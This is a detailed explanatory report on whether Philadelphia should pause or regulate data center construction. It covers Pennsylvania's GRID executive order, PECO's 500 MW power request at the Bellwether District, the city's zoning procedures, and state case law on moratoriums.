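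Bair and McGarvey represent the people who would build data centers, so they have an obvious reason to prefer conditions on construction over a moratorium. But about half a dozen union leaders affiliated with the AFL-CIO stood with Senator Bernie Sanders in April when he called on Congress to halt data center construction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*.

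In its *No Technology Pledge*, the Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry agrees with the campaign that residents deserve a meaningful voice and that developers should have to meet clear standards. It opposes using a moratorium to achieve this and offers towns a model ordinance instead. It also proposes that any bill to ban data centers include a pledge to stop using the technology they power. The pledge is less persuasive than the ordinance, because a person can bank online and still have good reasons not to want a row of diesel generators nearby. The halt that Philadelphia's organizers want also would not close any existing data center.

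Data center companies have accepted part of the argument about cost. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, said the group was open to special utility rates that make large users pay for grid work, according to WHYY's *Pa. data centers*. Neil Bradley of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) said in July that data center operators "should pay their own way." People still disagree about which costs count and whether anyone can force a company to pay them.

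### What a developer must promise

Shapiro's Executive Order 2026-05, signed on August 18, 2026, is the most detailed version of this position. It relies on the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) standards, which Shapiro announced in February and published in detail in May. A developer accepts the standards by signing a consent order and agreement, which is a contract with the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection (DEP).

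The permit rules cover any data center with a peak demand above 25 MW whose developer applies for a state environmental permit after August 18. A building the size of the one in the Navy Yard would almost certainly have a lower peak demand than that. Projects that already have all their state permits can keep them, but any future project in Philadelphia would probably be fully subject to the order.

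DEP published a 33-page template for the contract on the day Shapiro signed the order. The most demanding terms concern electricity, according to Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). A developer must build, bring or buy enough additional generating capacity to cover the data center's full peak demand, and enough additional energy to cover its use over the year. A company therefore could not meet these terms by buying the output of an existing power plant that other customers depend on. The new supply generally has to be in the same part of PJM's grid as the data center.

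Some of that electricity must come from "clean firm" sources, such as nuclear and hydroelectric plants. The required share is 10% from 2027, 14.5% from 2030 and 32% from 2035, but a developer that falls short can pay instead. Even in 2035, about two-thirds of a data center's power could come from natural gas, which the Philadelphia campaign objects to.

The developer must also pay any grid cost that its project wholly or partly causes. Other commitments cover construction jobs, permanent jobs and at least $250 million in investment.

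The terms on water and noise are much looser. *The Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards*, from Pennsylvania's economic development department (DCED), require a developer to disclose its expected water use and source and to get an efficiency certification for the building. The template contract adds closed-loop cooling "where feasible," according to Fair Shake Environmental Legal Services and PennFuture's *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order* (2026). On noise, the developer must take public comments and offer to negotiate studies and mitigation with the local government. The standards set no limits in gallons or decibels, so a city that wants them has to write or negotiate its own.

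For people in Grays Ferry, the rules on backup power might matter most. A developer must use zero-emission storage or generators with strict pollution controls, and can run the generators only in emergencies and for legally authorized testing and maintenance. It must also install at least three air monitors whose readings the public can see. These terms would considerably reduce the risk to people with asthma compared with ordinary diesel generators, but some risk would remain.

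Consultation must start early enough for residents to influence the site and design, and it must include public meetings beyond those the law requires. The developer must also offer a community benefit agreement to the municipal and county governments. In Philadelphia these are the same government, so the developer would negotiate with City Hall. Fair Shake Environmental Legal Services and PennFuture point out that the template does not encourage developers to negotiate directly with community organizations. Philly Thrive, which refused to sign HRP Group's benefits commitment in 2024, would have no guaranteed place in these talks.

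A company that breaks its energy commitments could owe $25,000 to $100,000 per megawatt per day, Morgan Lewis reports. For a 100 MW data center, that is $2.5 million to $10 million a day. *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Makes Consent Agreements Key* (Bockis, Dixon and Witmer, 2026) gives the same range as a flat daily amount, which would be a far smaller threat to a large operator. In either case, the figures are negotiable in each contract.

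### What the state offers in return

The main benefit of signing is that it saves time. A large project usually needs the city's approval and several state permits, including ones for earthmoving and wastewater.

| | Developer signs | Developer declines |
|---|---|---|
| State permit review | DEP reviews each application as it arrives | DEP waits until the project has all its local approvals and any water authorizations it needs |
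| State permits | DEP issues them one by one, once the project has its local approvals | DEP issues none until it has reviewed every application |
| Sales tax exemption on equipment | Available | Unavailable |
| GRID terms | Binding, with penalties | Not binding; existing law still applies |

Local approval and environmental permitting can each take several years, according to Bockis and colleagues. If each takes two, a developer that signs could go through both at once and finish in a little over two years, while one that declines would need about four. K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Data Center Executive Order Adds New Development and Permitting Requirements* (2026) concludes that the order "can operate like" a moratorium for a developer that declines.

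The order keeps the slower route open for developers that have not made a binding commitment, although the governor's press release describes DEP as evaluating applications only from those that have. *What Shapiro's new data center order does* (Meyer, 2026) confirms that a developer could still build without signing.

### How Shapiro's position changed

Dixon and Rowley's *Pennsylvania's New GRID Standards* described the standards as part of Shapiro's earlier effort to attract large-scale data center investment to the state. At that stage, a developer that met the standards could join the state's Fast Track program for major projects and get tax benefits. The August order removed all data centers from Fast Track, including those that accept the standards. It also barred state agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data center projects.

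Shapiro's language changed too. At the signing, he described companies "recklessly" pushing data centers as "greedy" and "predatory," according to The Express' *Gov. Shapiro signs data center executive order. Critics say it falls short* (2026). He told NBC News that conversations with residents had changed his view, in remarks that the Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026) republished. In May he had visited Archbald, a borough in northeastern Pennsylvania with several proposed data centers.

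Politics probably played a part as well. National opposition to new data centers had risen 12 points in four months, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development*. Shapiro was running for reelection against Stacy Garrity, a Republican who had called for a pause.

The standards changed less than the rhetoric. The May version already included most of what a developer has to promise, and the order added an enforceable contract and required local approval first. Shapiro still opposes a statewide halt. His deputy chief of staff, Sam Robinson, told a state board that "this is a big state" and argued that some places could host a data center without upsetting anyone.

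### What the order can do in Philadelphia

Philadelphia writes its own zoning law under home rule, which lets Pennsylvania cities that adopt a charter govern themselves. The order's approval requirement includes approvals under home rule, so DEP could not issue permits for a large data center in Philadelphia until the city had approved it.

That would remove one source of pressure on local officials. Before the order, a developer could get state permits and start moving earth while the local zoning decision was still pending. David Sanko, who directs the state association of township supervisors, told Meyer that local officials can feel pushed to approve a project once work has begun.

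But local approval does not necessarily require a vote, since a project that existing zoning allows may need only permits from L&I. The order gives Council no new power to block a project or pass a moratorium, so Shapiro's promise that a community has to say "yes" depends on the city's own code.

A developer must also document that its project is consistent with the local comprehensive plan, which Philadelphia's Planning Commission writes. This might give the city some extra influence, although the order does not specify who settles disputes over the plan's meaning.

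Other parts of the order have less force in Philadelphia. The city's own air pollution agency handles air permits, so DEP's leverage would come mainly from other permits and the tax exemption. The ban on nondisclosure agreements covers only state agencies, so city officials could still sign them.

The sequence also has a drawback. If a developer declines the contract, the city has to decide before DEP has begun its review, and Bockis and colleagues warn that local officials may not know what environmental problems the state will find. That information would be especially useful at the Bellwether District, where the soil is still contaminated.

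### Why say yes at all?

Supporters of conditions also argue that companies will build data centers somewhere regardless. Mark McManus, president of the national plumbers and pipefitters union, said that if his union backed a moratorium, the data centers "would still be getting built," according to Spotlight PA (2026).

McManus is probably right if only one city halts construction. A company that cannot build in Philadelphia can look in Bucks County or Virginia. The claim weakens as more places impose halts, because companies have fewer good sites left. Even if the claim is true, supporters still need to show that Philadelphia would benefit from hosting a data center, either because a city site is better than the alternatives or because the project would bring the city something worth having.

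One possible argument is that old industrial land is a better place for a data center than farmland. Building at the Bellwether District, where the deed rules out homes and parks, would spare open land elsewhere and put the data center close to an existing urban grid. Nobody prominent seems to have made this argument publicly for Philadelphia. The grid advantage may also be smaller than it looks, since Exelon's proposal for a hypothetical data center there included a large new substation.

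Robinson has argued nearly the opposite, suggesting that data centers might make sense in parts of Pennsylvania with "one house every square mile," where a project would affect few people. City land may have less value as open space, but many more people live close enough to hear the equipment or breathe generator exhaust. The refinery site is therefore a reasonable choice only if the conditions on noise and pollution are strict and enforced.

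Unions also worry that a halt would deter investors. The Cleveland Building and Construction Trades Council's *Wondolowski slams county data center guide* warns that local moratoriums "can quickly become job killers" and predicts the loss of tens of thousands of construction jobs in the county around Cleveland. The council has an interest in protecting those jobs, but a halt could still discourage a company that has to choose sites years in advance, particularly if it does not know what rules will follow.

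Strict conditions can also discourage companies. The day after Shapiro signed his order, Good (2026) reported for S&P Global that industry analysts thought it might push projects out of Pennsylvania. Anyone who opposes a pause because it would drive away investment has to accept that strict standards might drive some away too. The advantage of standards is that a company can use them to work out whether its project is still worth building.

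Some environmental groups also see value in conditions. In the Environmental Defense Fund's *Shapiro executive order sets guardrails for Pennsylvania data centers*, Michael Zimmerman said the state could capture the economic benefits without making families pay more for electricity or adding pollution to communities. Dawone Robinson of the Natural Resources Defense Council called Shapiro's executive order "a strong start" and said there was more to do.

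On August 31, 2026, President Donald Trump posted that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor," and that China would benefit from the movement against them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to stay 'backwards and poor'* (2026).

### Can voluntary standards protect anyone?

Shapiro's GRID terms bind only the developers that accept them. A company willing to wait longer and pay sales tax can decline them, and the order then does not require it to bring its own power or install cleaner generators. Fair Shake Environmental Legal Services and PennFuture, two Pennsylvania environmental organizations, argue that protecting health and the environment should not depend on a developer's consent.

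Developers that do sign may agree to different terms, because DEP negotiates each contract separately. Robinson's slides for the Pennsylvania Governor's Office describe the agreements as having "some flexibility built in." A company with a large project and other states to choose from could be in a good position to bargain.

The administration replies that hardly any developers will decline. Meyer reports that it considers a large project very unlikely to succeed if the developer has to secure every permit at once, and that a project without the tax exemption would struggle to compete. The two environmental organizations partly agree, noting that a data center can lose millions of dollars in revenue each day it is not operating, which makes a faster permit a strong incentive.

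This reply is plausible for a company racing to build AI capacity, but less convincing for a developer that already expects long delays or finds new power plants more expensive than waiting. The number of signed contracts, and how closely they follow the template, will be better evidence than either side's predictions.

The University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy raised a related problem in *Data Center Regulation (Or Not) in Pennsylvania*, apparently before the order. The center argued that developers would have no further reason to follow the standards once they had their expedited state permits, unless lawmakers tied the standards to the tax exemption. Shapiro has since tried to fix this without the legislature. The contract stays in force after DEP issues the permits, and the state can take back tax benefits from a company that violates it.

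Some of this might not survive a lawsuit. Bockis and colleagues note that some permitting programs require DEP to act within a set time, and that an executive order cannot override those deadlines. Shapiro says he is "without question" within his authority.

A statute would be more secure than Shapiro's order. Representative Joe Webster introduced HB 2650 to make the standards a legal condition of state tax benefits, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Legislation to Codify Governor Shapiro's GRID Standards Introduced in Pennsylvania House*. Shapiro's office blames Senate Republican leaders for refusing to act on data center protections and describes the order as what he could do on his own. Even under Webster's bill, a developer could give up the tax benefits and ignore the standards.

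Philadelphia's Council could go further by writing limits on noise, generators and distance from homes into the zoning code. These would apply to every new data center, whether or not the developer had signed anything with the state. Most of the terms on power supply and grid costs would remain outside Council's control. Until Council passes such limits, conditions on data centers in Philadelphia would depend on the city's general rules and whatever each developer agreed to. Someone who favors conditions could therefore reasonably support a short pause while Council writes them.

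## Is a large data center coming to Philadelphia?

Someone has asked PECO for enough electricity to run a hyperscale data center at or near the Bellwether District, but nobody has publicly proposed to build one. City planners and the site's owner, HRP Group, both reported no data center proposals as of late August 2026, according to Perrin. A company can ask a utility for power years before it asks the city for a permit.

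### How planners chose two sites

Planning Commission spokesperson Bruce Bohri told Perrin that planners looked for vacant, industrially zoned sites larger than 40 acres. Only the Bellwether District and 2600 Grant Avenue met all three criteria. Bohri said the commission had not intended to advertise either site to developers.

The criteria presumably reflect what a developer would want. Vacant land has no buildings to demolish, industrial zoning may spare the developer a rezoning vote in Council, and a hyperscale campus needs room for a substation, generators and cooling equipment as well as servers. Hyperscale campuses cover 100 acres or more by Ladlee's rules of thumb, so a 40-acre minimum is low, and a higher one might have left only the Bellwether District.

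The criteria did not cover whether a site had enough power or whether its owner would sell or lease it. They could also exclude smaller properties that would suit dense AI equipment. A large data center already operates at Broad and Callowhill streets, just north of Center City, according to WHYY, and few properties in that area come close to 40 acres. The two sites are the most likely places for a very large campus, but they may not be the only ones.

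### The Bellwether District

The old refinery site covers 1,300 acres along the Schuylkill River, less than three miles from Center City. That is nearly 2% of the city's land, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Sponsor* page on HRP.

The fire that shut the refinery broke out on June 21, 2019. HRP, then called Hilco Redevelopment Partners, bought the complex out of bankruptcy for $225.5 million, according to WHYY's *The Bellwether District*. HRP took ownership on June 26, 2020. Perrin reported that another company had made a financially better offer and hoped to restart refining, so the neighbors could easily have ended up with a working refinery again.

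HRP has since cleared 950 miles of pipe, 300 tanks, more than 100 buildings and about 18 million gallons of oil and other hydrocarbons, Billy Penn (2025) reported after a public tour. Sunoco, which sold the refinery in 2012, is responsible for ground contamination up to that year, and HRP is responsible for anything later. At the time of the tour, HRP was still cleaning up 12 spots where contaminants had escaped during the refinery's last years or its demolition.

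Sunoco and HRP only have to make the land safe enough for nonresidential use. HRP plans to leave most of the contaminated soil on the site and cap it, largely with asphalt. In areas without a cap, Sunoco can leave lead in the soil at up to 2,240 parts per million, more than twice Pennsylvania's usual limit for nonresidential land. DEP, the state environmental agency, considers that level safe for workers and visitors. Marilyn Howarth, the University of Pennsylvania physician, told Perrin that the science on lead increasingly supports stricter limits. Mira Olson, an environmental engineer at Drexel, accepts capping for industrial land but warned that water can get through cracks in the cap and carry pollutants elsewhere.

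Sunoco added the ban on homes, schools and parks to the deed in 2012, with DEP's approval. The 2020 change that let HRP bring in other businesses left the ban in place.

A data center would comply with the ban, and its foundations and pavement could form part of the cap. The developer would still have to deal with soil vapors and flooding. HRP ventilates its warehouses so that the vapors don't collect inside, and it plans to raise every building above the 500-year flood level.

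HRP also has plenty of space left. It plans about 14 million square feet of buildings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bellwether District could soon announce its first tenants*. So far it has two major tenants:

- **DrinkPAK**, which cans beverages for other companies, is leasing a 1.4-million-square-foot plant and hopes to open it in early 2027, according to WHYY's *South Philly’s Bellwether District has its first tenant*.
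- **TerraPower Isotopes**, a nuclear science company that supports the development of cancer treatments, announced in March 2026 that it would lease 250,000 square feet, according to Ballard Spahr's *The Bellwether District* (2026).

HRP has also built two warehouses totaling 1.05 million square feet, which were still empty when it announced the DrinkPAK deal. Even if both have since been leased, about 11.3 million square feet, or four-fifths of the plan, remains open to other users.

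### 2600 Grant Avenue

This city-owned property passed the planners' screen, so it must cover more than 40 acres, but officials do not seem to have publicly stated its exact size.

In July, Octavia Howell denied that the city was considering a data center at this site. Her denial is fairly strong evidence because no developer could get the land without the city's agreement. The city could change its mind, but there is currently little reason to think a data center is coming there.

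### What PECO has planned

The evidence for a data center at Bellwether comes mainly from PECO's presentations to a PJM committee that reviews high-voltage transmission projects. When a utility wants to extend its network for a large customer, it first presents the need to the committee and later a solution. It then takes comments, checks that the work would not cause problems elsewhere on the grid, and adds the project to its local plan.

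On November 4, 2025, PECO (2025) presented need PE-2025-008. A new customer "in the Philadelphia, PA area" had asked for 75 MW in 2027 and 500 MW in 2029, which the existing network could not supply. On April 7, 2026, PECO (2026) proposed a solution and reported that the request had changed to 140 MW in 2029 and 500 MW in 2034, five years later than the customer had first asked for the full 500 MW.

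PECO would first run a temporary line to the customer from an existing line between its Elmwood and Grays Ferry substations. It would then build a new substation, Bellwether, on the line between Island Road and the Navy Yard, and connect the customer to it permanently.

Even the initial 140 MW would be enough for a hyperscale data center by the rules of thumb. The full 500 MW is roughly the average draw of 400,000 homes, or a fifth of the capacity of Pennsylvania's Susquehanna nuclear plant (2.5 gigawatts, according to POWER's *ferc order* news page). The Vineland data center that WHYY covered is a 300 MW project. PECO's routine projects are far smaller. PECO (2025) plans a new transformer at its Byberry substation to accommodate about 15 MW of growth in the North Philadelphia region, which is 3% of what this one customer wants.

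A customer's requested load is usually a maximum, so a data center with a 500 MW connection would probably draw less than that most of the time.

The connection accounts for only a third of the estimated cost. The rest is for reinforcing the network, including parts well outside the city, so it can carry the extra power.

| Work | Estimated cost ($ million) | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary line to the customer | 2.5 | December 2029 |
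| Bellwether substation and permanent connection | 172.0 | June 2031 |
| New 10-mile line from the Navy Yard to Richmond substation | 181.3 | September 2032 |
| Equipment at Plymouth Meeting | 1.7 | December 2028 |
| Equipment at Whitpain | 1.1 | June 2030 |
| Rebuilt 2-mile line between Trainer and Chichester | 18.0 | June 2029 |
| Rebuilt lines linking Linwood, Claymont and Edgemoor | 145.4 | June 2031 |
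| **Total** | **522.0** | |

The two connection items total $174.5 million, and the five reinforcements total $347.5 million. The combined cost, whoever ends up paying it, is $522 million, or slightly more than $1 million for each megawatt the customer requested.

Some of this spending might be necessary even without the customer. PECO justified the Navy Yard–Richmond line partly by saying it expected the Navy Yard to need a third high-voltage source. Without that line, the total falls to about $341 million. Some of the smaller items are still conceptual, so their costs could change.

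### Who is the customer?

PECO did not name the customer or describe its business, but *PJM PC/TEAC Briefs* (2026), in the trade publication RTO Insider, reported that the $174.5 million substation project would serve "a data center and biotech company in the Bellwether District."

The biotech company could be TerraPower Isotopes, which had announced its lease a few weeks earlier. Neither its building nor DrinkPAK's canning plant would be likely to need more than a small part of 500 MW. An electric steel mill can draw hundreds of megawatts, but nobody seems to have suggested one for the site. Even without RTO Insider's report, a data center is therefore the most plausible explanation for most of the request.

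The substation may also be designed for more than one user. It would have 20 circuit breakers, whereas PECO planned 11 for a substation serving a 600 MW customer in Fairless Hills, Bucks County. The extra breakers might be for other Bellwether tenants, or they might suit the layout of the nearby lines.

It is less clear who made the request. It could have come from a technology company that wants to run its own data center, a developer hoping to find such a company, or HRP itself. A technology company would be much more likely to follow through than a developer still looking for a tenant.

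### What HRP has said

At a public meeting in late 2025, around the time PECO first presented the request, an environmental advocate asked HRP whether a data center might come to the site. Amelia Chassé Alcivar, HRP's head of corporate affairs, replied, "I cannot confirm … I cannot deny," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. She advised caution about any press report that neither HRP nor the company involved had confirmed on the record, but she ruled out a traditional power plant there.

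That answer is weak evidence of a data center. At the same meeting, Alcivar would not comment on DrinkPAK, although HRP had already applied for a permit with the company's name in the title. HRP announced DrinkPAK's lease about a month later. Landlords often keep quiet until a tenant has signed, so HRP would probably have given the same answer whether or not it was negotiating with a data center company.

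Alcivar went further in December 2025, when she told the news site Technical.ly that HRP was not building data centers without a committed tenant but was "certainly entertaining those conversations," as Perrin later reported. HRP was therefore willing to consider a data center and may already have been discussing one, though her remark implies that it would not start construction until a tenant had committed.

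Before planners held their July briefing, PECO had already presented a substation called Bellwether at a public PJM meeting. PECO's slides suggest that someone was planning a project, although the planners were right that nobody had submitted a proposal to the city. A resident who heard only the planners' statement could easily have concluded that nobody was planning anything.

### How firm is the request?

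A request for power commits a customer to much less than a building proposal does. The customer tells the utility roughly how much power it wants, where and when, and the utility studies what it would have to build. The customer may not yet have a building design, a tenant or any money at stake beyond the cost of the study. A developer that has not settled on a location can also request power from several utilities for a project it will build only once.

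Jason Connell of PJM recognized this problem in slides on large new customers. Connell (2025) listed financial commitments from data centers and fewer duplicate requests among the ways to improve demand forecasts.

Even a signed contract may be backed by little money. ComEd, PECO's sister company in Illinois, had a contract for a planned 1.8-gigawatt, $20 billion data center. *FERC rejects ComEd’s cancellation of PowerHouse Hillwood data center contract* (Howland, 2026) reported that the financial guarantee was a letter of credit for $1. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, nevertheless rejected ComEd's cancellation of the contract. A weak project can therefore stay on a utility's list of planned projects for some time, and being listed does not show that anyone is about to build it.

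PECO's own recent requests have had mixed results. At the November 2025 meeting it presented three large new customers:

| Location | Full request | Later status |
|---|---|---|
| Fairless Hills | 600 MW | Apparently an Amazon data center, now under construction |
| Limerick, Montgomery County | 750 MW | Withdrawn by August 2026 |
| Philadelphia | 500 MW | Solution presented in April 2026 |

PECO (2026) withdrew the Limerick request nine months after presenting it and gave no reason. One withdrawal among three requests is too few to give a reliable rate, but it shows that a request for hundreds of megawatts can be withdrawn in less than a year.

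The Philadelphia request has lasted longer than the Limerick one. It has also gone further, because PECO worked out a detailed solution for it, including reinforcements in another utility's territory, and does not appear to have done so for Limerick. But the five-year delay in the full load might mean that the customer has become less ambitious. The delay might equally reflect how long the grid work takes, since PECO does not expect to finish the Navy Yard–Richmond line until late 2032.

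Someone was probably seriously exploring a data center at the Bellwether District in early 2026. It is much less certain that anyone will build one, and a first phase of around 140 MW looks more likely than the full 500 MW.

### Has anything happened since April?

PECO's later presentations reveal little about whether the project is still planned. PECO (2026) did not mention it in its June 2 slides. On August 4 it withdrew only the Limerick request, so the Philadelphia request was apparently still active. PJM's *Transmission Expansion Advisory Committee Agenda* (2026) lists no separate item for PECO at the September 8 meeting. The committee had scheduled three more meetings by early December, and PECO could have changed or withdrawn the project at any of them.

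A few months without news about the Bellwether substation would not be unusual. PECO presented its solution for the Byberry transformer in October 2024 and submitted it for the local plan 11 months later, in September 2025. At the same pace, the Bellwether substation would reach the local plan in about March 2027. If it is added, that would show that PECO was going ahead with the grid work, though PECO might still not name the customer.

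### What would settle the question?

The Fairless Hills project shows which documents would reveal whether the Philadelphia customer is a data center. PECO described the Fairless Hills customer just as anonymously. But when it asked for approval to build two short power lines in Falls Township, which includes part of Fairless Hills, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission recorded that they would run to a "customer owned data center." The lines branch off the same pair of existing lines that PECO had described in its slides.

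Utility Dive reported that FERC also approved an agreement between PECO and Amazon Data Services on paying for grid upgrades for a data center in Falls Township. Commissioner Chang named both companies in a separate opinion. A similar agreement for Philadelphia would be the best evidence of who the customer is and how much money it has committed.

A permit application to the city would be better evidence of what the customer intends to build. It may also be the first sign that residents see, as it was with DrinkPAK. A reporter or resident who wants early warning can watch the city's permit records for the Bellwether District as well as PECO's filings.

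PECO's schedule suggests roughly when a company might apply for a permit. HRP applied in October 2025 for a permit for DrinkPAK's plant, which is due to open in early 2027, about a year and a half later. A data center would probably take longer to build and equip, so a company that wanted to draw 140 MW by the end of 2029 would need to apply by early 2028. New city rules would take effect at about the same time if Council waited for the task force's final report.

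A one-year moratorium starting in January 2027 would probably leave this customer enough time to open in 2029. Unless Council ended it early, a three-year moratorium would force the customer to open later, seek an exemption or build somewhere else. A company that expected either moratorium would have a reason to file sooner.

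## Could a developer build before the city has rules?

A company could apply for a zoning permit for a large data center today if the landowner agreed. Organizer Hannah Sassaman has warned that a developer "could break ground today," but the developer would need permits first. At the Bellwether District, the project probably would not need a zoning hearing or a Council vote, and applying early could keep it under the current rules even if Council later changed them.

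### Does the zoning already allow it?

The Bellwether District is zoned I-3, for heavy industry. The *Philadelphia City Zoning Code* has no category for data centers, so the Department of Licenses and Inspections (L&I) would have to decide which existing use a data center fits. That decision would determine which of the code's procedures the developer has to follow.

| L&I's classification | Who decides | What the developer must show | Meeting with neighbors |
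|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed by right | L&I | The project complies with the code | Only if the project needs design review |
| Allowed by special exception | Zoning Board, after a public hearing | The project meets the code's conditions and won't harm the neighborhood more than such a use normally does | Required |
| Not allowed | Zoning Board, after a public hearing | The land's physical conditions rule out any use that the zoning allows, so the project needs a variance | Required |

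The first classification is the most likely. City planners told Perrin that the Bellwether District has the same zoning as a much smaller data center in north Center City. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that they also found that any site other than Bellwether and Grant Avenue would need a zoning change, which implies that these two would not.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. The older data center could have opened under an earlier code or with a variance, and L&I might treat a hyperscale campus with its own substation and rows of generators differently from a single building. L&I does not appear to have published a ruling on the question.

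If L&I required a special exception, residents would get a hearing, but the developer would still have an advantage. Once the developer meets its burden of proof, the Zoning Board must approve the project unless objectors show with objective evidence that the project is substantially likely to do unusual harm. A variance would be much harder to get, because HRP would have to show that it could not use the land as the zoning allows, and it has already built warehouses there.

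### What permits would a developer still need?

Even if the zoning allows a data center by right, the developer has several steps to complete before construction:

1. **Get the owner's consent.** Only the owner, or someone with a documented claim or written authorization, can apply for a zoning permit. At the Bellwether District, a technology company would need HRP's agreement.
2. **Satisfy the Water Department.** The department must approve the plans for stormwater, erosion and sediment before L&I can issue the zoning permit.
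3. **Go through Civic Design Review, if the project qualifies.** A city committee reviews certain developments and makes recommendations, which are only advisory.
4. **Get the zoning permit.** L&I checks the plans against the code.
5. **Get building and air permits.** The air permits cover equipment such as backup generators, and the city's strict rules could make them hard to get.
6. **Get state permits.** For a large data center these come last, because Governor Shapiro's August order requires local approvals first.

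A developer whose project needs design review can first apply for a conditional zoning approval, which covers the project's use, dimensions and parking. This lets the developer find out whether L&I will accept a data center before finishing the detailed design. It is less clear whether a conditional approval would protect the project from a change in the law, because the final plans must still comply with the whole zoning code.

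Residents have few chances to influence a by-right project. Civic Design Review includes a neighborhood meeting, but the review committee cannot block the project. Otherwise, the code's main notices come after L&I decides on the permit. By 5 p.m. on the next business day, L&I must post the permit online and email all councilmembers and the registered community organizations. The developer must display the permit at the site for at least 30 days.

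Opponents with legal standing could then appeal to the Zoning Board and argue that L&I had put the data center in the wrong category. The board would decide whether L&I had applied the code correctly, not whether the city wanted a data center.

Residents would have much more protection at 2600 Grant Avenue because the city owns the land. Nobody could apply for a zoning permit there without the city's authorization, so even without a moratorium, officials could keep a data center out by refusing to sell or lease the site.

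### Which rules would apply to an early application?

A developer with a *vested right* can finish a project under the earlier rules after the law changes. The *pending ordinance doctrine* limits that protection. It lets officials refuse a permit if the developer applied while the municipality was considering a zoning change that would prohibit the project.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *Boron Oil v. Kimple* (1971). A landowner wanted to build a gas station in a borough that was rewriting its zoning to prohibit one there. The borough had already advertised a public meeting and let people inspect the draft, so the court upheld the borough's refusal to issue a permit.

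Under Philadelphia's version of the doctrine, introducing a bill has no effect on permits. According to the City of Philadelphia's *Zoning Map and Text Amendments*, a bill becomes a "pending ordinance" only when a Council committee votes to send it to the full Council. From then on, L&I must apply any stricter rules in the bill to new applications.

Suppose a councilmember introduces a bill on February 4, 2027, to restrict data centers. One developer applied for a permit on January 4, and another applies on March 4. The table below shows what would happen if the bill moved at the pace of either of two real bills listed in the City of Philadelphia's *Zoning Legislation* (2026). A committee approved the first, on density bonuses, 20 days after its introduction. The second, which rezoned land in West Philadelphia, took 34 days.

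| | Faster bill | Slower bill |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | February 4 | February 4 |
| Committee vote | February 24 | March 10 |
| Mayor's signature | March 16 | April 7 |
| Rules for the January 4 application | Current code | Current code |
| Rules for the March 4 application | New rules | Current code |

The January developer avoids the new rules in both cases, while the March developer avoids them only if the committee is slow. The result is less certain if the bill becomes law while L&I is still reviewing an application, because the city's provision does not explicitly cover that situation. But the doctrine depends on the application date, so the developer would have a good argument for staying under the current code.

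Introducing a bill could therefore prompt developers to rush to file before its rules apply. A developer with plans ready would have three to five weeks to file, and possibly much longer. A committee took 82 days to approve one bill with new commercial restrictions in the Fifth District, and several bills from October 2025 were still waiting for a committee vote in late June 2026.

Council can move quickly. In 2025, it prohibited sales of drug paraphernalia in certain industrial districts. The bill cleared committee in 26 days and became law in 48. A data center bill could take the same form, since it would also ban a particular use of industrial land.

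The City Planning Commission can also affect the schedule. Council normally has to give it at least 30 days to comment on a zoning bill, and the commission can extend that period or respond early. The density bonus bill was on the commission's agenda a week after it was introduced, and Council passed it two days before the review period was due to end.

### How long can a pending bill protect the city?

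A bill that has cleared committee normally stays pending for four Council meetings. Before that time runs out, Council can pass a resolution to keep it pending for up to six months after the committee vote. L&I stops applying the bill if Council withdraws it or votes it down, or if the mayor vetoes it and Council doesn't override the veto in time.

A bill counts as pending only if it amends the zoning code or maps, so a nonbinding resolution or a separate order to hold permits would not qualify. A bill that takes effect at a later date or after a future event does not count either. If Council gave the industry 90 days' notice before a moratorium began, developers could use that time to file under the current code.

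The rule could help with the mayor's schedule because its basic time limit is counted in Council meetings (four), and Council does not normally meet over the summer. If a committee approved a bill in early June 2027, L&I could apply it through the summer while Council considered the task force's report. The bill could start with simple restrictions, because L&I must also follow any amendments Council makes while the bill is pending.

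### Why Upper Merion's new limits came too late

Upper Merion's new limits did not apply to Brian O'Neill's King of Prussia plan because he had filed it first. Residents celebrated when he withdrew a zoning appeal on October 19, but his attorney, Marc Kaplin, told DuChene that O'Neill was only changing tactics and would continue his lawsuits to force approval.

Pennsylvania's suburbs have less protection than Philadelphia against a developer who files early. Under the state's Municipalities Planning Code, they judge a land development plan by the rules in force on the day the developer files it, even if a new ordinance is pending. Babst Calland's *Court pending ordinance doctrine does not apply to land development applications* describes a case in which a developer named Jaindl filed a plan before a municipality passed a new ordinance in 2020. The court held that the ordinance had no effect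 on the plan.

In Philadelphia, a committee vote on a bill is enough to subject later applications to its stricter rules. Organizers are right that the city should act before a developer applies, but the bill does not have to become law by then.

### Can Council pass a moratorium?

The main Pennsylvania precedent on development moratoriums went against the municipality that imposed one. In July 1995, Hellam Township in York County halted most new residential development for a year while it rewrote its land-use rules, and later extended the halt by two months. Landowners submitted plans about two weeks before the new rules took effect, and sued when the township rejected the plans.

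Two lower courts ruled for the township, but the state Supreme Court reversed them. In *Naylor v. Township of Hellam*, Justice Zappala (2001) wrote that the Municipalities Planning Code gives a municipality no power to suspend development while it revises its rules. The court regarded this as a separate power from regulating development, one that only the legislature could grant, regardless of how long the suspension lasted. It ordered the township to review the plans under the rules in force when the landowners filed them.

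The Municipalities Planning Code does not govern Philadelphia. Council's zoning powers come from the city's home rule charter, according to the City of Philadelphia's *Administration and Procedures*. The *Naylor* decision therefore does not directly settle whether Philadelphia can pass a moratorium.

Home rule also gives the city a stronger argument for a moratorium than Hellam had. The court in *Naylor* assumed that a municipality has only the powers the legislature gives it, so Hellam lost because state law did not mention moratoriums. But Pennsylvania's constitution lets a home rule municipality use any power that the constitution, the legislature or its own charter has not denied it. For a home rule city, the same omission could be a reason to allow a moratorium.

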